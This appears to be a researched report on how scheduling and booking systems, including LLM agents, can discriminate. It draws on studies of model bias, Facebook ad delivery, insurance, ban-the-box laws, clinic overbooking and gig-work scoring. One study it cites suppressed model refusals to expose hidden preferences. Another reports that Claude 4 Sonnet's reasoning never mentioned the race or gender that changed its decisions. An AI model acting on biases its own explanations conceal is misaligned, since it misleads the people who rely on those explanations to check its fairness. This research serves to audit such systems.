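2. The text labeled the person's gender and race.
3. The text replaced the labels with a logic puzzle that had exactly one solution.

The researchers counted a decision against the person when a model favored the person at baseline but switched to the other option once it had the person's identity, and a decision in favor when it switched the opposite way. Each rate is a share of the cases in which that switch was possible. Replacing the labels with hard puzzles raised the rate of decisions against the person by an average of 4.4 percentage points, but raised the rate in favor by only 0.9 points.

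The Cue Visibility Gap is the net score with labels minus the net score with puzzles, where the net score is the rate in favor minus the rate against. A model that treated labeled and deduced identities alike would have a gap of zero. For non-binary people, the average net score was 12.5 − 9.4 = 3.1 points with labels and 13.8 − 14.3 = −0.5 points with puzzles, so the gap was 3.6 points.

Misidentification doesn't explain the shift, because the models solved the puzzles. The 13 models included in the averages identified both gender and race in 91% to 100% of cases, and nearly all the failures were answers that the researchers couldn't parse. Only Gemini 3 Flash misidentified anyone, in 4 of 1,200 cases. The shift was the same when the researchers counted only correct solutions. The averages leave out a fourteenth model, which gave too few usable answers about the dilemmas.

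A more serious alternative explanation is that the effort of solving a puzzle causes the gap. Shafiei and colleagues checked this with puzzles that had no demographic content. Hiding the label accounted for the gap in the frontier models, but the effort of solving the puzzle accounted for most of it in the smaller open models, which had the largest gaps. Some models didn't show the effect. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-235B shifted in the person's favor when the label was hidden, and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed.

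The 4.4 points also don't measure discrimination between groups, because men and White people lost favor too. White people's average net score was 2.9 points above Hispanic people's with labels and 5.0 points above with puzzles. That increase is more relevant to a booking agent, which has to choose between people.

Most models still shifted in the same direction when the logic puzzles used culturally typical first names. Booking agents don't handle such puzzles, but they do see cleaners' names, so an agent that behaves well when a test labels the cleaners by race may do worse with real profiles.

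A message's dialect can also suggest the sender's race. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) builds on a 2024 study in which Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models sentences with the same meaning in Standard American English and African American English. Most models linked the African American English versions to adjectives more negative than any human stereotypes of African Americans recorded since the 1930s. The associations were more favorable when the text named race, and training on human feedback widened this difference by suppressing only the overt racism.

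Abdullah and Orji extended the method to housing, with ten open-weight models and 260 sentences in four varieties of English. For each model, they compared the log-probability of adjectives describing the writer as a tenant, neighbor or roommate with the log-probability of the same adjectives after the Standard American sentence. After Nigerian Pidgin, the log-probability of negative words about tenants averaged 0.181 higher, which makes them about 20% more probable (e^0.181 ≈ 1.20). Among words about neighbors, "shady" became 74% more probable after African American English, and "foreign" became 135% more probable after Nigerian Pidgin.

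The evidence is weaker than these percentages suggest. The researchers measured the probabilities of words and didn't have the models choose tenants. Dialect moved those probabilities only 1.03 to 1.51 times as much as a trivial detail, such as whether someone likes red or blue. After text in Nigerian Pidgin, both "loud" and "quiet" became more probable for roommates, which looks more like confusion than prejudice. Still, the negative words differed by dialect in recognizable ways, and most of the ten models shared the pattern. A useful next test would be whether a booking agent treats a cleaner differently because of how the cleaner writes.

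### What a refusal hides

Many fairness tests ask a model to choose between groups and count a refusal as a fair answer. *Silenced Biases* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025) investigated what such refusals hide in ten older open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The researchers asked the models which of ten groups best fitted a description, such as a strong job candidate. Llama 2 13B normally gave a valid answer to only 18% of the questions.

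When the researchers suppressed the refusals, the models answered nearly every question and showed marked preferences. Llama 3.1 8B named Americans as the strongest job candidates in about 91% of its answers, compared with the 10% expected if it chose equally among the ten nationalities. To check whether suppressing refusals had itself distorted the answers, the researchers ran an established bias test on one model with and without the change, and the scores remained largely stable.

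Naming the best nationality is a strange task, and a model that does it badly might still judge two cleaners fairly on their records. The result mainly shows that a refusal isn't evidence of equal treatment. HireWatch also scores a refusal as 0% unlawful, which makes sense there because a model that refuses hasn't chosen any unlawful questions. But a booking agent usually still has to rank the cleaners after it refuses.

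### When instructions to be fair stop working

A developer could add a standing instruction such as "race and gender must not influence this decision." Earlier studies found that this worked on simple tests, and *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) confirmed it. When models were given one of four anti-bias instructions and résumés that differed only in signals of race or gender, the gaps in interview rates nearly disappeared.

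The gaps came back when the researchers added realistic details. With a company's name, location and culture description in the prompt, Mistral Small 24B's racial gap rose from 2 percentage points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking the models to reason first removed these gaps, but racial bias returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The researchers used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone.

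Whenever gaps appeared, they favored Black over White candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description of its culture caused the bias, but the bias persisted after they removed it. Someone checking a booking agent should therefore look for disparities in both directions.

Reading the models' explanations wouldn't have revealed the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Removing names didn't eliminate the bias either. When anonymized résumés listed an alumni group from Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, the open models favored them over résumés that listed Georgetown or Emory.

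Karvonen and Marks then tried to make the models' internal calculations neutral. A model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers compared the average activations for inputs that signaled White and Black people, and used the difference to define a direction, u. For a new activation v, the product v·u measures how far v points in that direction. They replaced v with v′ = v − (v·u − b)u, where b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. If those averages were 1 and 3, for example, every résumé would get the value 2 along u. They did the same for gender, in every layer of the model.

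This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every case, and usually below 1. It also reduced the college effect, even though the researchers had found the direction using separate, artificial data. That supports the idea that the models were inferring race from the colleges. Scores on a general knowledge test also fell, by between 0.1 points (Mistral Small 24B) and 3.7 points (Gemma 3 12B).

The method requires access to a model's internals, which a platform usually lacks when it rents a commercial model. It also changes only how the model represents the person, so it wouldn't correct biased customer ratings.

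## What happened when explicit choices were banned?

Rules in advertising, insurance and hiring have banned explicit choices that disadvantaged some groups. Facebook stopped advertisers from choosing an audience by age or sex, the EU's highest court stopped insurers from pricing by sex, and many American states and cities barred employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. The Facebook case is most like filtering requests to a scheduling agent, because advertisers could no longer ask for those audiences but Facebook's software still decided who saw each ad.

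### Facebook's targeting ban

In 2016, reporters at ProPublica managed to run housing ads that excluded Facebook users with certain "ethnic affinities", as Ali, Korolova and colleagues recount in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019). The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued in 2018, and in a March 2019 settlement Facebook agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or ZIP code.

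The advertiser's choices only determine who is eligible to see an ad. Whenever Facebook has room to show a user an ad, it runs an auction among the ads for which that user is eligible. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for an ad's score:

Total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

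The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Suppose an employer bids $10 per click, and Facebook predicts a 3% chance that a man will click on the job ad and a 2% chance that a woman will. Leaving quality aside, the ad scores 30 cents for the man and 20 cents for the woman. If the best competing ad scores 25 cents for both, the man sees the job ad and the woman doesn't, even though the employer asked to reach both. The prediction has the same role as the expected rating in the cleaning platform's ranking.

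Ali and colleagues ran ads for eleven kinds of job, using five different pictures for each. All the ads ran at once for 24 hours, with the same target audience and bidding strategy. In the most extreme cases, the audience reached was 90% male and 72% White for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi jobs. Audiences for their housing ads ranged from 51% to 72% Black, depending on the property. The researchers never targeted users by sex or race, so the 2019 ban would not have prevented these differences.

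Facebook was evidently classifying the pictures in ads automatically and predicting who would be interested, not just learning from who clicked. The skew was there from the start of each run. When the researchers swapped the pictures on a bodybuilding ad and a cosmetics ad after six and a half hours, their gender mixes switched within an hour, with no significant change in how often men and women clicked. The researchers then made pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square. Among all US users, the ads with invisible "masculine" pictures still reached about 60% men, compared with about 45% for the invisible "feminine" ones.

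Such predictions may well be accurate on average. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) cites work showing that if groups respond at different rates, equal delivery will reduce performance somewhat even when the predictions are perfect. But even if the software's predictions are accurate, a woman who wants a lumber job still doesn't see the ad.

Prices can also skew who sees an ad. Ali and colleagues found that the audience for the same ad went from over 55% men on a very low budget to under 45% on a high one, presumably because other advertisers bid more for women. This finding applies poorly to scheduling because a booking agent usually doesn't bid against other agents for providers.

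### An audience tool that couldn't see gender

The 2019 settlement also changed Lookalike Audiences, a tool that let advertisers upload a list of people and have Facebook find others like them. For housing, job and credit ads, Facebook applied unawareness across its platform by replacing the tool with Special Ad Audiences, which did not use fields such as age, gender, relationship status, religious or political views, school or ZIP code.

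Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, uploaded lists of 10,000 New York voters with a known share of men to the Lookalike tool and to the Special Ad tool, which does not use gender. They then ran the same ad to the audiences that each tool produced. When the list contained only women, the ad's audience was 96.1% female with Lookalike and 91.2% female with Special Ad. When the list contained only men, the audience was over 99% male with Lookalike and over 95% male with Special Ad. Removing gender therefore reduced the skew only slightly.

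Facebook didn't report race, so the researchers used its reach estimates to work out how many North Carolina voters of known race each new audience contained:

| People on the uploaded list | Tool | Black voters included | White voters included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White | Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

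In these figures, the relative gap between Black and White voters is wider with Special Ad Audiences, the tool that was supposed to reduce bias. But when Sapiezynski and colleagues repeated the test with 20 separate lists for each race, the skew was slightly smaller with that tool. They also didn't know the race of most people in the audiences, so they call the racial results suggestive.

Sapiezynski and colleagues then played an employer who wants more people like its current staff. They matched 11,000 Facebook employees by email address and advertised jobs to the resulting Special Ad audience. The people who saw the ad were 88% men, compared with 54% for an audience built from random phone numbers. The researchers regard this result as natural for a complex system and don't accuse Facebook of building the tool badly or breaking the settlement. Redundant encoding would explain it. A booking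 agent that offers "someone like my last cleaner" would be doing much the same thing with less data.

### Measuring the audience and correcting it

In June 2022, the Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, and immediately settled. The complaint covered Meta's delivery algorithms as well as its targeting tools, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*. Meta denied wrongdoing but paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, Reuters (2022) reported. Meta gave up Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and announced in *Updating Special Ad Audiences for Housing, Employment and Credit Advertisers* (2022) that it would drop them for job and credit ads too.

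Meta also had to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which changes the delivery itself. Imana and colleagues describe how it works:

1. It calculates each group's eligible ratio. This is the group's share of all the ad views, for any advertiser, that the ad's eligible users received in the last 30 days.
2. Once the ad is running, it calculates each group's delivery ratio, meaning the group's share of this ad's views.
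3. It adds up the absolute differences between the two ratios and halves the sum. Meta calls the result the variance, though it isn't the variance of ordinary statistics.
4. It raises or lowers the ad's bids for particular users to bring the variance down, and then measures again.

If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 0.5 but the ad's views are 40% male and 60% female, the variance is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, meaning a tenth of the views would have to move from women to men. In the job-ad example above, multiplying the bid by 1.3 for the woman would raise the ad's score from 20 to 26 cents, enough to beat the competitor's 25.

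Meta takes gender from users' own profiles. Austin (2023) explains in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* that Meta has no record of race, so it estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes, with noise added to protect privacy. Meta therefore uses ZIP codes to check whether delivery of these ads is skewed, although it bars advertisers from targeting them by ZIP code. The part of the system that adjusts bids doesn't receive any individual's race or gender, only a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurements. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if the system works, the effect is the same as using those traits directly. A platform that corrected its booking agent this way would have to decide whether it matters that the traits are used only indirectly, and a court might have to decide that too.

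The settlement set targets for the share of housing ads that must stay within a given variance. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) found that Meta met every target between May and August 2024. Among ads with more than 1,000 views, 95.1% had a variance of at most 10% by sex, against a target of 91.7%. For estimated race, the figure was 85.5%, against a target of 81.0%. But Meta pays Guidehouse for the review and supplied the totals it used.

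Imana and colleagues independently checked the system by running the same ads with and without it, in 36 pairs. They turned it on by labeling ads for things like golf and hair products as housing ads. Racial variance was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the system and below 10% in all 18 with it. Gender variance was mostly below 5% even without the system. The researchers had to estimate the eligible ratios from the corrected ads' own average audience, which probably makes those ads look somewhat closer to the target than they were. The audiences still clearly shifted. Black users accounted for 60–65% of the hair product ad's views without the system and 43–44% with it.

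Ads with the system reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost advertisers 12.02% more. In four of six tests with the hair product ad, fewer people in both compared groups saw it, which Imana and colleagues call leveling down. The system had reduced the disparity partly by showing the ad to fewer people. A booking agent would do the equivalent if it left Thursday's slot empty to keep the percentages even, though a platform paid per booking has a strong reason not to do that.

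Meta's measure also has gaps. It counts views instead of people, so an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as balanced. It also gives small and large campaigns equal weight. Imana and colleagues calculated from data on political ads that a platform allowed to miss the target on 19% of its ads could choose the largest ones and leave 78.9% of all views uncorrected. They don't say that Meta does this. A scheduling platform with a similar target could meet it in 80 small towns and miss it in the 20 cities where most of its cleaners work.

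Meta extended the system to job and credit ads in October 2023, with no legal obligation to meet the same targets. When Imana and colleagues labeled the hair product ad as a job or credit ad, Black users still accounted for 55–60% of its views, much closer to the figure without correction. The test covered only one product and three audiences, but the correction was weak for job ads, which resemble bookings more than housing ads do.

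### Where the advertising case stands

Court oversight of the settlement was due to run until June 27, 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. The targeting ban now extends beyond the original settlement. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, updated in May 2026, still bars advertisers from choosing a gender or ZIP code for housing, job and financial ads, and Lookalike Audiences are unavailable for them. But advertisers can still upload lists of their own customers, and Meta dropped planned restrictions on such lists in the US, according to its *Version 22.0*. A company whose customers are nearly all White could therefore advertise to a nearly all-White list without naming a race.

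Since December 2021, Meta has required advertisers in Europe to declare job ads and accept limits on targeting. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has nevertheless ruled that Meta discriminated by gender in how it showed job ads, a lawyer for the women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann told Anadolu Ajansı in October 2026 (*Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*). She said the case began with the campaign group Global Witness, which had paid to run real job ads on Facebook with gender-neutral wording and pictures.

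Google has had the same problem as Facebook. Corpus and Koenecke worked with a US state agency that used Google ads to promote help for small businesses and wanted half of its audience to be women. Google kept showing the ads disproportionately to users it had labeled male. Advertisers on Google can target users labeled male or female, but not users whose gender Google doesn't know. The researchers therefore split the budget among new campaigns that used gender targeting but still included the unlabeled users, and the skew shrank.

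This remedy depends on being able to target by gender, but platforms forbid demographic targeting in American ads for housing, jobs and credit. A ban on explicit choices can therefore stop advertisers from correcting the software as well as from excluding people. A request filter could have the same side effect, for example if it refused a manager who asked the agent to check whether Black cleaners were getting enough work.

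### Insurance prices without sex

EU law had banned insurers from setting individual premiums by sex since 2007, but it let member states allow exceptions where statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in risk. In the *Test-Achats* ruling of March 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down this option with effect from December 21, 2012 (European Commission, 2011).

Car insurance shows the effect most clearly, because young men have more accidents and had been paying more. A few months before the deadline, cover in Britain cost men £111 more on average, according to price-comparison data in Claims Journal (2012). Uswitch (2013), another comparison service, looked at quotes for more than 20,000 drivers before and after the change. Within a month, the gap between men's and women's premiums fell from 14% to 2%, as women's premiums rose 8% and men's fell 6%.

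Young women paid for most of this. Uswitch put the increase for women of 17 and 18 at 50%, while Canadian Underwriter's *Young female drivers in U.K. saw premiums rise 22%* (2013) reported 22.1%, or £231, for those aged 17 to 19. These figures differ too much to treat either as exact. Newcastle University (2016) described the evidence on the ruling's effect in Britain as limited, and a gap measured after one month is weak evidence of what insurers did once they had rebuilt their models.

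Insurers could still use other information, because the ruling let premiums vary with a driver's overall risk. The AA, a British motoring association, said in *Gender Neutral Insurance* (2012), on the day the ruling took effect, that prices based on occupation or age could still lower some women's premiums. If an insurer charges builders more than nurses, men will on average pay more. The insurer might charge builders more because they drive vans full of tools, or because its model uses the job to guess the driver's sex. Either or both of these reasons could explain the remaining 2% gap.

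This ban narrowed the disparity far more than Special Ad Audiences did, probably because insurers had entered sex directly into their price formulas. Removing it immediately eliminated a large effect, whereas Facebook's tool already had thousands of other signals. Banning a trait would therefore help most on a scheduling platform whose agent uses that trait in its scores. A request filter doesn't change the scores, so the British result supports inspecting the ranking formula rather than filtering requests.

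### Hiding criminal records from employers

"Ban the box" laws prohibit employers from including a box on job applications for people to tick if they have a criminal record. Employers can usually still ask later in the hiring process. Supporters hoped the laws would help people with records get a first interview and, since Black men are more likely to have a record, reduce racial gaps in employment.

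Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, tested the effect of ban-the-box laws by sending about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after the laws took effect. They randomly varied the applicants' race and whether they had a felony conviction. Employers that asked about criminal records were 63% more likely to call back an applicant without a conviction than one with a conviction.

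At the companies that had to remove the box, White applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the law and 43% more after it. Employers could no longer reject an application over a record they couldn't see, but they seem to have used race to guess who had one. Agan and Starr favor the explanation that employers exaggerated the real difference in conviction rates.

It is less clear whether this reduced employment. *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"* (Doleac and Hansen, 2020) compared places that adopted the laws at different times and estimated that the laws reduced employment among young Black men without a college degree by 3.4 percentage points, or about 5%. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (Burton and Wasser) corrected errors in how that study had coded the laws. The estimate hardly changed in the Current Population Survey,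 but the effect was no longer detectable in the much larger American Community Survey. The employment estimate is therefore doubtful. The callback result is more reliable because Agan and Starr assigned race at random, though it covers only two places and the first stage of hiring.

People made these decisions, and they may have relied on stereotypes that a model trained on accurate data would not learn. Software can still make the same kind of substitution. If a cleaning platform hid background checks from its agent but kept asking it to avoid customer complaints about safety, the agent might rely more on names and neighborhoods. It would then be using race as a proxy for a criminal record, whereas the usual worry is that an agent will use other information as a proxy for race.

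A request filter wouldn't cause this by itself, because refusing a request for "nobody with a record" leaves the records in the agent's data. The risk arises when a platform responds to the same concern by deleting the field that holds them. Cleaners without a record then lose the only evidence that could have cleared them.

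## What do schedulers do with ratings, location and past bookings?

Schedulers often use past bookings, ratings and location to decide who gets which slot. A filter that blocks explicitly discriminatory requests would allow all three, but using any of them can leave one group with worse slots or less work. Sometimes the information is wrong, as when prejudiced customers give good workers low ratings. In other cases the information is accurate and the harm comes from how the scheduler uses it, so more accurate data wouldn't help.

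### Patients who might not turn up

Many clinics book two patients into the same slot because they expect some not to come. *Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2021) studied software that chooses who shares a slot. Using data from a large specialty clinic, it found that such systems make Black patients wait about 30% longer than other patients. The data covered about 40,000 appointments on the US East Coast (Jercich, *Study: Scheduling systems lead to longer wait times for Black patients*). About 60% of the clinic's patients were White and 30% were Black (Healthcare Brew, *Black patients wait longer to see their doc*, 2023).

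The software has two parts, as Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues (2022) explain in *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI*. A machine-learning model first predicts how likely each patient is to show up. An optimizer then looks for the schedule that minimizes a weighted sum of patients' waiting time and the doctor's idle time and overtime.

Both parts can work as intended and still produce a racial gap. The clinic's Black patients did miss more appointments, for reasons that can include poor transportation and difficulty getting time off work. Double-booking the people most likely to be absent is also efficient. Two patients who each have a 60% chance of coming will both turn up 36% of the time, compared with 81% for two who each have a 90% chance.

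Shanklin and colleagues give an example with four half-hour slots and five patients. A and B are likely to come and are not Black, while C, D and E are Black and less likely to come. A gets the first slot, D and E share the second, C gets the third and B the last. If D and E both come, one of them waits half an hour, and so does C. B waits only if C, D and E all come, and A never waits.

To see how large the gap could be, suppose that A and B each have a 90% chance of coming and the others a 60% chance. The table gives the average wait of each patient who comes, first in this schedule and then in one that puts the same five people in a different order:

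| Patient | Original slot | Average wait | New slot | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9:00 | 0 min | 9:30 | 0 min |
| B | 10:30 | 6.5 min | 10:30 | 10.8 min |
| C (Black) | 10:00 | 10.8 min | 9:00 | 0 min |
| D (Black) | 9:30 | 9.0 min | 10:00 | 9.0 min |
| E (Black) | 9:30 | 9.0 min | 10:00 | 9.0 min |

In the original order, the Black patients wait 9.6 minutes on average and the other two wait 3.2. In the new order, the averages are 6.0 and 5.4 minutes. The predictions are the same and D and E still share a slot, so changing the order is enough to nearly close the gap. But the doctor now runs over by an average of 9.7 minutes instead of 5.8, and B waits longer.

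### What it costs to close the gap

Samorani and colleagues tested several ways to change the system. The simplest was to drop the predictions and treat everyone as equally likely to come. Another was to keep the model but remove the patient's zip code, marital status and employment status. The researchers also tried two new objectives for the optimizer. A "race-unaware" objective minimized the waits of the individual patients expected to wait longest, while a "race-aware" one minimized the waits of the racial group expected to wait longest. Shanklin and colleagues report the results:

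| Method | Remaining racial gap in waiting | Loss of schedule quality |
|---|---|---|
| Standard system | about 30% | none |
| No individual predictions | none | 14% |
| No zip code, marital or job status | 10% | 4% |
| Race-unaware objective | 8% | 4% |
| Race-aware objective | not significant | 1% |

Removing the three features helped considerably, but a patient's past no-shows still correlated with race. The race-aware objective left a smaller gap and produced a better schedule, which is a strong argument for changing the optimizer's objective instead of withholding information from it. This objective probably worsens the schedule so little because it only has to even out two group averages. The optimizer can still use every prediction and assign the bad slots to any patients within each group.

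The 1% figure doesn't show which patients are worse off, however. Schedule cost adds everyone's waiting together, so it can barely change even when some patients wait longer, as B does in the example. Harris, one of the researchers, calls the method "a rare win-win-win situation" in INFORMS's *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021), but it may not be a win for a reliable patient who now has to wait. The researchers defend the method on ethical grounds, and Jercich quotes their premise that it is wrong to punish Black patients because a model predicts they are less likely to come.

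The legal rules for clinics may not apply to other kinds of scheduling. Samorani told Healthcare Brew that clinics are allowed to use any characteristic to predict no-shows, whereas the law regulates the use of protected traits in lending and hiring. A cleaning platform that put race into its objective would have to consider whether the law treats its bookings like hiring.

It is also unclear how many clinics have a problem this large. *Bringing Precision to Pediatric Care* describes a no-show model built for double-booking, and *A Predictive-Prescriptive Analytics Framework for Fair Computed Tomography Scheduling* (2026) says that appointment-scheduling models rarely consider fairness. But predictions vary in quality. More than 142 health care organizations use a no-show model from Epic, a maker of medical records software. *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show*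 (Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues, 2025) tested the model's first version on 92,457 patients in Texas. Given one patient who missed an appointment and one who didn't, the model assigned the higher risk to the one who missed it only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also predicted about 14% fewer no-shows among Black patients than occurred. A clinic that double-booked on these predictions would therefore often pick the wrong people, and its racial gap could differ from the one Samorani and colleagues found.

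Agovi and colleagues instead wanted to use the prediction to decide whom to contact before an appointment. A clinic can use the same prediction to give a patient a worse slot or to offer help. *Behavioral and Engagement Predictors of Arthroplasty Clinic No-Shows* cites a study by Tarabichi and colleagues in which staff phoned high-risk patients. Fewer patients missed their appointments, and the racial gap narrowed, mainly because more Black patients came.

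### Missed shifts at Deliveroo and Glovo

Food-delivery companies have used attendance records to decide which riders can book shifts first. Deliveroo did this in Italy until November 2, 2020, according to Purificato (2021) in *Behind the scenes of Deliveroo's algorithm*. The company estimated how many riders it would need and offered that number of shifts each week. Riders with the highest scores could start booking at 11 a.m., while the others had to wait until 3 p.m. or 5 p.m. and choose from what remained.

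Two measures determined a rider's score:

- **Reliability** fell when a rider booked a shift, didn't cancel at least 24 hours ahead and didn't log in within 15 minutes of its start.
- **Participation** counted how often a rider was available at the busiest times, between 8 and 10 p.m. from Friday to Sunday.

A rider who joined a strike at short notice on a Friday evening could therefore lose reliability points and miss a chance to gain participation points. The rider might then have to wait until 5 p.m. to book in the next round, after others had taken the best shifts. The system treated a rider who was sick the same as one who had overslept.

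Three unions sued, and on December 31, 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's booking system was discriminatory. According to Vice's *Court Rules Deliveroo Used 'Discriminatory' Algorithm*, the court found that Deliveroo ignored why riders were absent and so unjustly penalized those who had legitimate reasons. It also found that the company could be liable even if it hadn't intended to discriminate. The court ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000 and to publish the decision. Deliveroo replied that the ruling concerned an optional booking model that it no longer used, and that its riders could now choose freely when and where to work.

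The case is limited evidence about race or sex discrimination because it was mainly about strikes and union activity. Italian anti-discrimination law protects "belief", and Purificato explains that the court interpreted this to include union membership. The Marco Biagi Foundation's *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna* notes that the unions' complaint also covered absences caused by disability or a child's illness.

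A later Italian judgment, Tribunale di Palermo (2023), dealt directly with disability, age and religion. Foodinho, part of the Glovo group, gave its couriers an "excellence score" that determined who could book shifts early. The score rewarded couriers for completing many deliveries in the last 28 days and for working at busy times such as weekend evenings. It also depended on customers' reviews and missed shifts. The court accepted that Foodinho didn't know its couriers' personal circumstances, but found indirect discrimination against couriers whose disability, age or family situation made it harder to compete. It found the same for religion, at least for Jewish couriers who observe the Sabbath.

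Foodinho argued that the score affected only the choice of shifts, not the number of orders, and that few shifts filled up completely. The judge answered that choosing one's hours first is an advantage in itself, and that a disadvantage exists even if it is rare. Under this ruling, leaving protected traits out of the data doesn't excuse a scheduler, because the judge objected to a "blind" system that made people compete while ignoring the circumstances that put some of them at a disadvantage.

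Two features of the Palermo case limit how far other courts might follow it. Italian law allowed the unions to sue over potential discrimination without identifying anyone harmed, so the judge didn't need statistics on actual bookings. Foodinho also gave no business reason for the scoring rules, arguing instead that the score protected couriers by giving them access to shifts on objective grounds. A company would have had a better defense if it had explained why it needed experienced couriers on Saturday nights and why it couldn't find them in a less harmful way.

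### Changing the rating scale

Ratings, unlike attendance records, contain another person's opinion. On the home-services platform that Jun, Botelho and colleagues studied, non-White workers earned less because their star ratings were slightly lower. The platform then replaced its five-star scale with a thumbs up or thumbs down without advance notice, which let the researchers compare ratings before and after the change.

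The researchers analyzed 100,759 jobs in the US and Canada, according to Rice Business' *Thumbs Up*. After the switch from star ratings, they no longer found a racial gap in ratings or income. Rice Business says the gap disappeared entirely for new workers, who presumably had no old star ratings on their records. A platform that changes its scale but keeps the old averages could therefore keep some of the bias.

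The researchers think small prejudices can affect five-star ratings because customers don't agree on what four stars mean. A customer may consider four stars a compliment, while the platform treats it as a poor result. With thumbs up or thumbs down, customers judge only whether the work was good.

*A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* summarizes online experiments in which the researchers tested this explanation. Participants who were reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality were more likely to give non-White workers low star ratings. This reluctance had less effect on ratings when participants chose thumbs up or down. When the researchers kept the five stars but told participants to consider only whether the performance was good or bad, reluctant participants also rated non-White workers more favorably. Some of the benefit of thumbs may therefore come from asking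 a clearer question, which a platform could do without changing its scale.

The researchers call for replication and for tests with female workers. A two-point scale loses detail, but they consider the loss small because 85% of customers already gave five stars. If a platform needs more detail, they suggest asking several specific yes-or-no questions. For example, a cleaning platform could ask whether the cleaner arrived on time and whether they finished the agreed rooms.

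Even when a rating scale gives two groups nearly equal ratings, a very selective agent can widen the gap. Rice Business reports that White workers received positive ratings 95.9% of the time and non-White workers 95.4%. The difference may be due to chance, but suppose it were real and an agent booked only cleaners with 20 positive ratings out of 20. About 43% of White cleaners would qualify (0.959^20), compared with 39% of non-White cleaners (0.954^20), an impact ratio of 0.90. That ratio is much better than those in the earlier star-rating examples, but treating 19 and 20 positive ratings as equally good would raise it further.

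Customer ratings can affect restaurant servers' shifts when a manager makes the schedule. Brookings' *How customer feedback surveys perpetuate workplace inequality* describes a study of 259,281 customer surveys from 25 locations of an American chain. The restaurants assigned customers to servers in rotation, so every server had a similar mix of customers. After adjustments for experience, workload and other factors, ratings averaged 0.6% lower for minority servers than for White servers, and 0.8% lower for women than for men. A drop of 0.1 points on the ten-point scale would move a typical server from the 50th to the 42nd percentile and increase the risk of losing shifts. At the typical score of 8.75, the gap for minority servers is about 0.05 points, half that amount. The study couldn't measure everything that customers might react to, such as a server's personality.

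### When reviews reduce discrimination

Reviews can also help workers whom customers would otherwise judge by their group. Without any reviews, a customer may have only a name and photo to go on. Lambin and Palikot (2026), in *Fighting discrimination with reputation*, examined this on BlaBlaCar, a French platform where drivers sell spare seats on long trips. Passengers see a driver's name, photo and reviews before they book. The researchers used names and facial recognition to identify minority drivers, meaning those with Arabic or African names or whose photos suggested such an origin. They compared these drivers with similar nonminority drivers at different stages:

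| Driver's experience | Seats sold by minority drivers | Revenue of minority drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 reviews | 9.6% fewer | 11.6% lower |
| 6–15 reviews | 8.3% fewer | 8.2% lower |
| More than 15 reviews | 1.7% fewer | 3.3% lower |

The pattern could have arisen if unsuccessful minority drivers had left the platform, but Lambin and Palikot found no sign that they left at higher rates. A 2018 railway strike allowed a better test, because demand for rides jumped on strike days and people who happened to be driving sold about 50% more seats and collected reviews faster. After the strike, new minority drivers who had driven on a strike day earned €2.86 more per trip than those who hadn't. For new nonminority drivers, the gain was €1.78. Experienced drivers had no measurable gain, which fits the idea that early reviews matter most. The evidence that minority drivers gained more is suggestive,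 since the difference between the groups was significant only at the 10% level.

The researchers also built a mathematical model of passengers' beliefs. It estimates that passengers expected a new minority driver to provide a quality of 3.06 out of 5, whereas those drivers' actual ratings averaged 4.92. Each good review therefore had a large misconception to correct. The model allowed Lambin and Palikot to estimate how different conditions would change the gap in the profit that new minority and nonminority drivers could expect over time:

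| Condition | Gap in expected profit |
|---|---|
| Passengers never revise their beliefs about the group | €49.10 |
| Less informative reviews | €39.10 |
| BlaBlaCar as it was | €32.70 |
| More informative reviews | €26.00 |
| Passengers begin with correct beliefs | €16.90 |

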